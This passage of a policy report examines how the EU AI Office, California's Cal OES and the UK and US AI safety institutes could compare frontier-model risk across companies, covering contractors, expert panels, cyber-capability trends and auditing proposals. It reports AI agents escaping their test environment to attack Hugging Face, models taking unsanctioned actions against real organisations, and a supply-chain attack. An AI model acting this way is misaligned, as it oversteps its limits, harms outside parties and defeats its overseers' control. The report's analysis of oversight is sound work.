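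Even so, more reports would not necessarily reveal a shared tester. A developer could answer every question on Cal OES's short form accurately without naming the company that ran the test or the benchmark it used. Cal OES could invite developers to add these details. Developers have to describe the chain of events on the EU form, so they might name the tester there, and the Office can ask for the name if they do not.

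Even a generalist who had the names could find a shared tester in an afternoon. It would be much harder to find out whether a shared benchmark had caused the same behaviour in different companies' models. Somebody would have to read the agents' transcripts from each company, decide which agents were cheating and which were confused, and test whether the behaviour recurred when the tasks were solvable. Three specialists with generous access needed six days on site to understand part of what happened at one company.

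## Outside experts and contractors for the EU AI Office

A unit of about 40 people cannot have a specialist for every question that an incident like the Hugging Face attack raises. The Commission has therefore hired contractors and appointed a panel of independent experts, and the AI Act also lets it have outside evaluators test a model. What these people can learn about risk across companies depends on the tasks the AI Office gives them and the documents it lets them read.

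### Six contracts for technical assistance

In the summer of 2025 the Commission invited bids to help the Office monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9,080,000. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August.

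The Commission split the work into six lots, or separate contracts. Five deal with one kind of risk each, and the sixth pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents. The notice for the tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), asks the contractors on the five risk lots for broadly the same things:

- workshops with the Office that produce a risk model, scenarios of harm and thresholds;
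- new evaluations that only the Commission holds;
- a way to fit existing public evaluations into the same framework;
- a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments;
- complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously) and uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task);
- regular briefings on new models, sources of risk, safeguards and incidents.

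A consortium led by FAR.AI won the first lot and will work with the Office for three years on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Its team will design risk models, evaluations and a toolkit for checking compliance. The table lists the contractors that have announced a role.

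| Lot | Subject | Announced contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group (lead), TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, with academics from Leiden and Oxford |
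| 6 | Software for testing agents | – |

The sums are modest. Over three years, €9.08 million is about €3 million a year, which is within the range estimated earlier for the basic pay of the 40 contract agents planned for 2027. If the six lots had equal shares, each would get about €500,000 a year. The six organisations on the CBRN lot would then get about €84,000 each per year, less than the top basic salary of a single legal officer at the Office. METR and Redwood used $400,000 worth of model access to investigate one incident. A contractor that had to buy that much access would spend most of a lot's annual share on it.

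### No lot for the industry as a whole

None of the six lots is about risk across companies. The closest task is the regular briefing, which could alert the Office to similar incidents at two developers. But contractors who rely on public information would miss incidents that were not made public. The tasks in the notice do not include reading developers' filings, and contractors could read these filings only if the Office decided to share them, within the Act's confidentiality rules.

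The contracts could still supply the common scale that the filings lack. If the CBRN contractors run the same test on two companies' models and apply the same threshold, the Office can compare the models without reconciling the companies' own methods. The Commission keeps the new tests private, which helps because developers cannot train their models on the questions.

Five separate risk models will be harder to combine. The Hugging Face attack involved both hacking and a loss of control, so it belongs to two lots. Both teams might count it, or each might leave it to the other. Someone also has to work out whether an AI model that is moderately dangerous in three respects is worse than one that is very dangerous in one. The notice does not assign this work to any contractor.

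Another gap is that no lot is mainly about how well developers protect their own models from theft. The lot on cyberattacks is about what people or models could do to others. In August 2026, the Office asked developers about this protection, and it needs people who can judge the answers.

### Sixty experts with other jobs

The scientific panel has broader expertise. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, a press release of 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced the appointment of 60 members for two years. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, including risk modelling, cyberattacks, the protection of model weights and the measurement of computing power.

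The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who worked on the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Unlike the Office's staff, members do not have to be EU citizens. Eleven of the 60 are nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area, including Canada, the United States and China.

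The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk, helps develop evaluation methods and templates, and supports national authorities that ask for expertise. It can also vote by simple majority to send the Office a formal alert about a model's risks. The Office must process the alert within two weeks. The call introduces the tasks on general-purpose models with the words "in particular", so the list appears to leave room for a study across companies if the Office wants one.

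The panel's main constraint is its members' time. Most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission. Members should attend meetings, comment on documents and put "the necessary effort" into their tasks, but neither the call nor the regulation that governs the panel sets a number of days. If each member gave ten days a year, an illustrative figure, the panel would provide 600 days of work, equivalent to just under three full-time people at 210 working days a year.

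The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides fees only for work that the Office requests. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead such a task and two contributors, and it pays them at rates that follow its general rules. Members may also start work on their own initiative, without a fee. All members can claim travel expenses. An academic who noticed a pattern in several companies' incidents could therefore study it only unpaid, unless the Office adopted the idea.

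The panel also has no general right to see developers' information. A rapporteur who needs it must get the support of a third of the members (20 people) and show that the task would be impossible without it. The Office then has two weeks to approve or refuse the request. If it approves, the Commission sends the request to the company, and only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the answer, for a limited time and for the stated purpose. The regulation sets out no procedure for showing the panel the model reports and incident reports that the Office already holds.

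By the earlier estimate, reading eight developers' answers to the August requests would take 48 person-weeks and comparing them would take eight. If three panel members split the work, the reading would take each of them 16 weeks, which is unrealistic for people with university jobs, but the comparison would take each less than three weeks. In a cross-industry study, the panel could therefore do the comparison, which requires the most judgement, if the Office's staff read the answers and summarised them in comparable terms.

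The panel has already come close to such a study. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's account lists these subjects but gives no conclusions. If the discussion relied on published accounts of the incidents, the panel could have reached the same conclusions without the Office's filings.

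### Outside evaluators under Article 92

The Office can also have a model tested. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Members of the scientific panel may carry out these evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A member who does so must give up any panel task where the evaluation could compromise their impartiality.

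Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes using evaluations to follow up on insufficient answers. The tender notice gives another purpose, which is to investigate systemic risks across the EU. This second purpose could be valuable for cross-industry analysis, because Article 91 ties each request for information to the compliance of the company that receives it. Under Article 92, the Office could probably give the same test to several companies' models to study a danger they share, even if it suspected none of the companies of breaking the rules.

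Such tests would produce some of the best evidence available, since the Office would not have to rely on each developer's choice of method. But an evaluator with access only to the model can learn what it can do, not whether the company monitors how its staff use it or acts on warnings. The METR and Redwood investigators needed transcripts and conversations with staff to learn why OpenAI's agents had behaved as they did.

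The regulation's rule on fees covers the panel's advisory tasks but sets no fee for an Article 92 evaluation, so the pay for that work is less clear. The tender includes payment for complex evaluations on request, and its notice cites Article 92, so contractors may do many of the Article 92 evaluations.

The Office can appoint experts from its own panel fairly easily, but more evaluators would not solve the problem of access, because the Office cannot make another government let them test a model. The Office's long wait to test Anthropic's Mythos followed export control orders from the US government, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. An EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again.

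### The Joint Research Centre and ENISA

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, runs the panel's secretariat together with the Office. The secretariat does administrative work: it looks for conflicts of interest, checks that members follow the rules and handles requests from national authorities. Working there does not give staff access to the information from companies, which the regulation reserves for the rapporteur and contributors.

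The Joint Research Centre also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose specialists help enforce the Digital Services Act. They study how large platforms' algorithms recommend and moderate content, which is a different subject from frontier model safety.

ENISA has a permanent seat on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, as do the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) and three standards bodies (FRA, 2026). The 174 members with two-year terms come from companies, universities and civil society. ENISA can use its seat to advise on the security side of the Act, but the forum is unsuitable for comparing AI companies' confidential reports because its members include their competitors.

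### How scarce are the skills?

One reason for the Office to use contractors is that it has difficulty hiring. People who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen are rare, and few of them want a six-year contract in Brussels. Through one contract, the Office can use SecureBio's biologists, SaferAI's risk modellers and Equistamp's evaluation engineers without persuading any of them to move.

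The same specialists have other government clients. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded SaferAI a contract to review how the country's AI Security Institute assesses risk. The department did so without a competition, for technical reasons (DSIT, 2025).

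These contracts support the argument that the skills are scarce and suggest that contractors arrive with relevant experience, but they weaken the argument about surge capacity. After an incident at a large developer, officials in Brussels, London and Washington might all call the same few people in the same week. The tender notice provides for evaluations on demand but gives no response time. The Office would be safer if its contracts specified one.

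Contracting is faster than recruitment, but not by much. Technopolis started work in January 2026, about five months after bids for the tender closed in late August 2025. The Office had still not completed its first calls for technology specialists after nine months. The Commission invited applications for the panel on 16 June 2025 and appointed its members almost a year later. Once contractors and experts are in place, however, the Office can use them without these delays. It convened the panel's special meeting without recruiting anyone, although the meeting took place 11 weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

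### Can outsiders be independent?

An evaluator who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Panel members therefore may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. A former employee of a developer can therefore join the panel, but outsiders can see the connection.

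Wijk's membership shows how hard it can be to decide whether an expert is independent. He was already on the panel when he and his colleagues agreed terms with OpenAI for their investigation. The work was unpaid and its findings embarrassed the company, so it would be odd to treat him as working for OpenAI, but it depended on access that OpenAI controlled. Excluding everyone with such an arrangement would deprive the panel of people who have seen a developer's internal evidence. The qualification about independence lets the Commission judge each case, which seems better than a blanket ban as long as the Commission explains its decisions.

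The tender notice sets out no comparable rule for contractors, though the detailed contracts may. Anthropic's incidents, which began in an outside evaluator's test environments, show why one is needed. If the Office hired such an evaluator, it might be asking a company to investigate its own mistake. The Office could reduce this risk by making contractors disclose their work for developers and by giving sensitive tests to a team without such ties. Because there are few specialists, it may sometimes have to accept a known conflict and ask a second team to check the result.

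Some conflicts of interest don't involve developers' money. SaferAI, which helps assess CBRN risks for the Office, also helped organise the July letter on enforcement that Soares reported. A company facing a fine could argue that SaferAI wanted strict enforcement from the start. Technopolis helped the Office prepare the code of practice and now works on tools for enforcing the Act. Neither fact shows that their tests will be biased, but both are reasons for the Office to make sure another team can repeat any result it bases a penalty on.

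The Office also has close links with the panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate as the Office's lead scientific adviser, and the Commission's list of panel members still included him in November. He can explain the Office's needs to the panel and the panel's advice to the Office. But if he keeps both roles, he may have to assess advice he helped write.

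### What the Office has to keep in-house

Much of the outside help will end at about the same time. The panel's first term ends in mid-2028, Technopolis finishes at the end of that year and the CBRN contract ends around early 2029. The Commission can renew the panel's members, and the contractors will leave behind risk models, tests and templates. These materials will help a successor repeat a test, but they are less useful for finding out which results the evaluators distrusted or what a developer's staff explained in a meeting. The risk models will also need revision as the technology changes, and whoever revises them will have to understand the reason for each assumption.

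The Office can keep more of this knowledge if its own staff take part in the work. The tender partly provides for this by requiring contractors to hold the risk-modelling workshops with the Office. Staff who help choose a threshold can later explain why it is too low. The panel's members lose access to company information when their task ends, so the Office has to keep a permanent record of their reasoning.

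All this takes staff time, which the AI Safety unit has little of. If each of the six contracts needs half of one technical employee's time for workshops, briefings and checks on the contractors' results, together they need the equivalent of three people, or 15% of the 20 technical staff assumed earlier. These employees also have to be good evaluators. A contractor may report that a model could not help with a weapon when a more determined attempt would have shown that it could, and a project manager who has never tested a model would probably accept the report. The UK institute has experienced evaluators who can challenge an outside review of its methods, while the Office depends on contractors for many of its methods.

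Three is also about as many people as the unit could spare for cross-industry analysis, so the contracts could easily take up the staff who might have done it. The Office can avoid this by giving both jobs to the same small team. They would see all five risk models through the contracts, and as Commission staff they could read every developer's filings. They could then use the contractors' thresholds to compare the companies and take disputed cases to the panel.

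## Government AI safety institutes as partners

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have full-time staff who test frontier models from several developers, often before release. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed the US body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both bodies could help the AI Office and Cal OES compare different companies' models on one scale, which is the hardest step when working from companies' filings.

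### Staff, money and legal standing

The UK government set up its institute, AISI, in 2023 to research AI safety and security. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is at least five times the 20 technical staff assumed earlier for the EU's AI Safety unit.

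AISI gets access to models by agreement with developers. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It is a research body, so it could not fine a developer that stopped cooperating.

The US centre is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. AP's November 2026 report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. This implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, report a slightly higher figure for the US centre, $11.0 million, and a request to raise it to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year.

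NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions and $56 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2026. The centre's $11 million is about a fifth of that, so its proportional share of the positions would be roughly 18. The request adds 34 positions and $17 million to the AI programme. The centre's own increase is also $17 million, so most of the new positions are probably for the centre. If Congress approves the request, the centre might have about 50 people.

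The centre has no statute of its own yet. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give it one, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Until Congress passes such a bill, the administration can reorganise the centre as it likes. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. NIST's head now also runs the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to decisions on AI.

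Critics told AP that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped the move would bring it more money and attention. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, which is a more immediate problem for regulators elsewhere because Cal OES or the AI Office could have used published assessments without asking permission.

### How the UK institute measures hacking ability across companies

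In May 2026 the UK institute published a study of how fast AI models are getting better at hacking, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It measures each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert would need. The tasks ask the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for example by taking a program apart or attacking a website. The method has four steps:

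- The institute gives each task a duration. For over a third of the tasks, it timed human experts. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates.
- It runs the models with the same simple software and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
- From each model's success rates, it estimates the task length at which that model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
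- It takes the most capable models at each point in time, whichever company made them, and fits one exponential curve to their results.

The curve has the form H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated d at 8 months, and in February 2026 at 4.7 months. The revision roughly doubles the growth over a year:

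- with d = 8, 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times
- with d = 4.7, 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either rate predicted. At the February rate, the time horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and the institute published this result about eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

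The institute did not announce a new doubling time based on these results, saying it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the models succeeded so often on the long tasks that the suite could not show where they would begin to fail. It also had few human timings for those six tasks. With the token limit lifted, the models would have succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

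The trend before these two models is better supported. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used ten security experts and 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Lyptus used a 50% reliability threshold instead of 80%, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but all are under six months.

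The institute then built harder tests. One, Zero Energy, simulates the well-defended network of a company that does sensitive research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

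These results have limits too. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The results so far cover only OpenAI's models, although the institute plans to test other companies' models.

Zero Energy did not last long, and the same could happen to the private tests that the AI Office's contractors are to build over three years. A test built in the first year may be too easy by the third, when every leading model passes and the scores no longer show differences between companies. The Office will need people who can recognise this and replace the test. The UK institute has such people because this work is nearly all it does.

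### Capability is only part of the risk

The cyber trend is cross-industry analysis, since no single developer's results would show it. But it covers only what models can do, not incidents or safeguards. The trend would look the same if thieves had stolen one company's model, or if another company did not know what its customers were doing. Companies' filings should include such facts, but they lack a common measure of capability.

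A regulator that had both developers' risk reports and an institute's test results could make comparisons that neither source allows alone. Suppose two developers each describe the cyber risk from their models as moderate, and the institute finds time horizons of one hour for the first model and eight hours for the second. The second developer may have much better safeguards, or it may be using "moderate" for a higher level of risk. The AI Office could ask the second developer which explanation is correct.

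The institute has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. According to AISI, recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company's safeguards stop criminals from using its model to hack, they may give defenders only about half a year before criminals can download an equally capable model. Readers can't determine that period from the company's own filing, because it depends on competitors.

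Both UK and US evaluators do some work beyond testing capabilities. The UK institute (AISI) tries to defeat companies' systems for monitoring their own models. It has also had to investigate an incident in its own tests, in which AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October 2026 it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the target relies on). The institute therefore has direct experience of finding the cause of such an event, but it would have a conflict of interest if a regulator asked it to judge whether the model, the developer or the tester was at fault.

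### Access by consent and access by right

The institutes have evaluators and test results, and the regulators have legal rights to information. This table's staff figure for the US centre is the estimate based on its share of NIST's budget.

| Body | Staff for frontier AI | Money | Testing models | Reading developers' filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Over 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year, implied by AP | By agreement | Only if someone shares them |
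| US centre | About 18 positions | $10 million to $11 million a year | By agreement | Only if someone shares them |
| EU AI Office | About 40 in the AI Safety unit | €46.5 million reported for the whole Office | By legal right | By legal right |
| Cal OES | 2 positions | $618,000 a year | No right | By legal right, for incidents and internal-use summaries |

Voluntary access has worked well for testing. The UK institute published results for Mythos Preview in spring 2026, whereas the AI Office was still struggling to get access to Mythos shortly before the Office's formal powers began in August. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the centre versions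 of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which reveal more about what a model can do.

The weakness of this testing is that the developer sets the terms. It can offer a few days of testing instead of a few weeks, or decline to show how it monitors its own staff. It might also offer less access if the results went to a regulator. A company that now gives an institute access to a model without safeguards would have to consider that a bad result from the UK institute could help the European Commission justify a fine. The institutes therefore have a reason to keep some distance from both the EU AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services.

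This worry is weaker for models on the EU market, because the AI Office can demand to test those itself even if a company refuses the UK institute. The worry is stronger for models that a company uses only internally, where the Office's rights are in dispute and the institutes may depend entirely on the company's goodwill.

### What the regulators may share

Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information, where necessary, with *regulatory authorities* of non-EU countries if it has an arrangement with those countries that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither institute regulates AI companies, so on a plain reading the AI Office could not send them a company's model report under this provision, even with such an arrangement.

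California's rules allow more sharing with the federal government, but only of incident reports, which Cal OES could send to the US centre. Those reports may be few and brief, and Cal OES has the least freedom to share the internal-use summaries, which need an experienced evaluator.

The simplest way to avoid the restrictions in both laws is to get the developer's consent. A company can give an institute the same document it gave the regulator, or let the regulator pass it on. The AI Office could ask signatories of the code of practice to let the UK institute comment on the cyber section of their model reports. Companies with good evaluations might welcome a second opinion from people they already work with, but companies with weak evaluations would have more reason to refuse. The comparison might therefore omit the companies that most need outside review.

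Safety institutes can share methods and tools across borders without anyone else's consent. The UK institute gives away much of its testing software, including Transect, which helps evaluators follow an AI agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. A regulator that obtained as many transcripts as the Hugging Face attack produced would need a tool like this. The institute has also published how it made its test environments more secure in 2026, which should interest the Commission as it builds its own.

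### Agreements and joint tests

The institutes cooperate with one another more than with the two regulators. In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. Later that year they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it less capable than the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The UK institute agreed to work more closely with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement in June. The UK institute announces these agreements on its blog, which lists none with the AI Office or Cal OES.

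The AI Office is connected to government AI safety institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Commission helped found it in 2024 under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good practice in evaluation. A year earlier, they had jointly tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

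That exercise was meant to improve testing methods and did not rate developers. It is still useful to the AI Office because companies would find it harder to dispute a method that evaluators in several countries had tried. With common methods, developers might also have to run fewer similar tests for different governments. Cal OES is not among the members, which are countries and the EU.

Both regulators could use the incident definitions that American federal agencies have published. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. A near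 miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition of a control incident does not require death, injury or a billion-dollar loss, so it could cover events that SB 53 leaves out.

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to fit this definition, because the agents left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because its models treated their attacks on real organisations as part of the exercise, so lawyers could argue about whether those attacks were uninstructed. If Cal OES invited developers to mark such events on its form, it would at least learn how each company classified them.

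A common definition also needs a common way of recording evidence. In May, more than 400 people from government, industry and research attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants wanted shared reporting formats, consistent terms and better preservation of evidence. They noted that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents difficult to reproduce. An analyst who receives only a summary may therefore be unable to check it.

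### Federal opposition to state AI rules

Politics may prevent cooperation between Cal OES and the US centre even where the law allows it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and required the Commerce Department, which the US centre is part of, to identify the most onerous ones.

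The order's stated reasons are that fifty sets of state rules would be hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and would slow American companies in their competition with other countries. It also claims that some state laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that others regulate business outside the state.

The argument about start-ups is weak against SB 53, because the law's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also does not tell developers what opinions their models may express. The objection to many sets of rules is stronger, because if several states defined an incident differently, developers would spend time classifying incidents and analysts would find the reports harder to combine. Federal evaluators with a single reporting system and access to classified intelligence could analyse risk across the industry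 better than Cal OES. But the US centre does not have such a system, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

A federal official who helped Cal OES interpret its filings would thus be helping a state administer the kind of law that the President wants to replace. Information would most likely flow only from California to the federal government, which could accept the state's incident reports for national security reasons without endorsing SB 53. Cal OES would gain little unless federal evaluators shared their assessments of the reports.

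The AI Office faces a similar difficulty. The US centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A March presentation by NIST (2026) also listed support for the adoption of American AI abroad. These aims don't rule out technical work with the Commission, and agreeing on one test might save American companies from having to take two. But the centre's staff would have to show that their help served American interests, and the Commission would have to ask whether their advice on an American company was impartial.

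The UK institute has no comparable instruction to resist other governments' rules. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, so some of its staff may work within a couple of hours' drive of Cal OES's headquarters near Sacramento. The two people in the SB 53 positions could not show institute staff a developer's summary, but they could ask, in general terms, how to tell a thorough test of a model used inside a company from a superficial one. They could then reread the summaries with the answer in mind.

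## California's auditors, verification organizations and proposals of November 2026

California has no public testing body like the UK institute, but it has begun to organise private auditors. Governor Newsom's advisers want the state to require frontier developers to use them. If the auditors did their job well, Cal OES would receive filings that competent people had already checked, though someone would still have to compare them across companies.

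### Two laws about auditors

Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

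An audit of compliance with SB 53 and an assessment by a verification organization can reach different results. The auditor could confirm that a developer had published a safety framework and followed it. But SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a company with a dangerous model could pass the audit. A verification organization is supposed to assess how dangerous the model is.

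The state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) runs both schemes. SB 813 was meant to lead to certified verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom set earlier milestones in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). GovOps must publish its application requirements, procedures and criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete the first steps on the registry by 1 December 2027. The order provides no money for this. GovOps must also give the Legislature a plan for CalCompute, a public computing service, by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

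CalMatters pointed out that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The laws therefore cannot give Cal OES a complete set of audits. A developer with a good safety record might volunteer for an audit, but one with something to hide could decline. The laws also do not appear to require auditors to send Cal OES their findings in a common form, since the November recommendations propose a new duty to give regulators unredacted findings.

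GovOps may be able to fix part of this without new legislation. When it writes its criteria for verification organizations, it could ask applicants to show how they would record basic facts about every assessment, such as the number of testing days, which safeguards were off and the hardest task the model completed. If developers chose to be audited, their audits would then be comparable on at least those points, even when different organizations carried them out.

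### The November recommendations

Newsom's order also told GovOps to consult Cal OES and national experts and recommend changes to state law by 16 November. It asked them to consider at least four:

- verification organizations that work on site at every large frontier developer and carry out periodic audits;
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file;
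- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would test on an ongoing basis;
- a wider definition of a critical safety incident, to cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer.

GovOps had 59 days and four outside advisers: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who became the first White House Chief Digital Officer. Press accounts mention no dissent among them.

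Newsom announced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report is dated 16 November, the day it was due, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu Agency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the proposals more fully. None of the proposals is binding until the Legislature acts.

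| Subject | Law in December 2026 | Recommendation | New work for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Voluntary | Mandatory during training, development and deployment | License auditors, perhaps assign them, and read their findings |
| Standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards | Write the standards and keep them current |
| Incident reports | Narrow definition, 15 days | Wider reporting, 48 hours | Assess more reports, faster |
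| Emergencies | No power to shut down a model | Immediate shutdown order | Judge the evidence, defend the order in court, investigate afterwards |
| AI that designs AI | No cap and no duty to disclose computing use | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it; the state may set limits | Decide on a limit and check that companies keep to it |

The accounts differ on which companies the standards would cover. Newsom's announcement refers to standards that "all AI companies" must follow, whereas Anadolu describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The state would supervise perhaps eight companies if Anadolu's description is right, but could supervise hundreds if the standards cover all AI companies. Most of those hundreds pose no catastrophic risk, yet the same analysts would have to spend time on their paperwork.

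The proposal on standards improves on the question in Newsom's order, which suggested verifying filings against standards that a verification organization considered adequate. Two organizations could have chosen different standards, so their approvals could have meant different things. With a state baseline, every developer's filing would have to meet the same minimum.

### Who would do the state's part?

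The published accounts name an agency for only some of the work. GovOps is already responsible for certifying verification organizations. Cal OES would investigate after every shutdown order, identify the lessons and update safety guidance, according to UA.News. "State officials" would issue the order. A bill would have to specify which officials, and who receives the auditors' findings.

Dividing the work between GovOps and Cal OES would create a new obstacle to cross-industry analysis. Suppose GovOps received the auditors' findings while Cal OES kept the incident reports and the internal-use summaries. An auditor might find that a company's monitoring missed one kind of behaviour, while the company's summary relied on that monitoring. Neither agency would see the contradiction unless they exchanged documents, and SB 53 does not expressly provide for sharing the summaries. A bill could solve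 this with a one-sentence provision letting named staff in both agencies read all of these documents.

The duty to investigate after a shutdown is the closest the recommendations come to cross-industry analysis, because guidance based on one company's failure could protect the others. But the duty would begin only after the most extreme event, so if three companies each contained a similar escape before anyone ordered a shutdown, nobody would have to look for a common cause.

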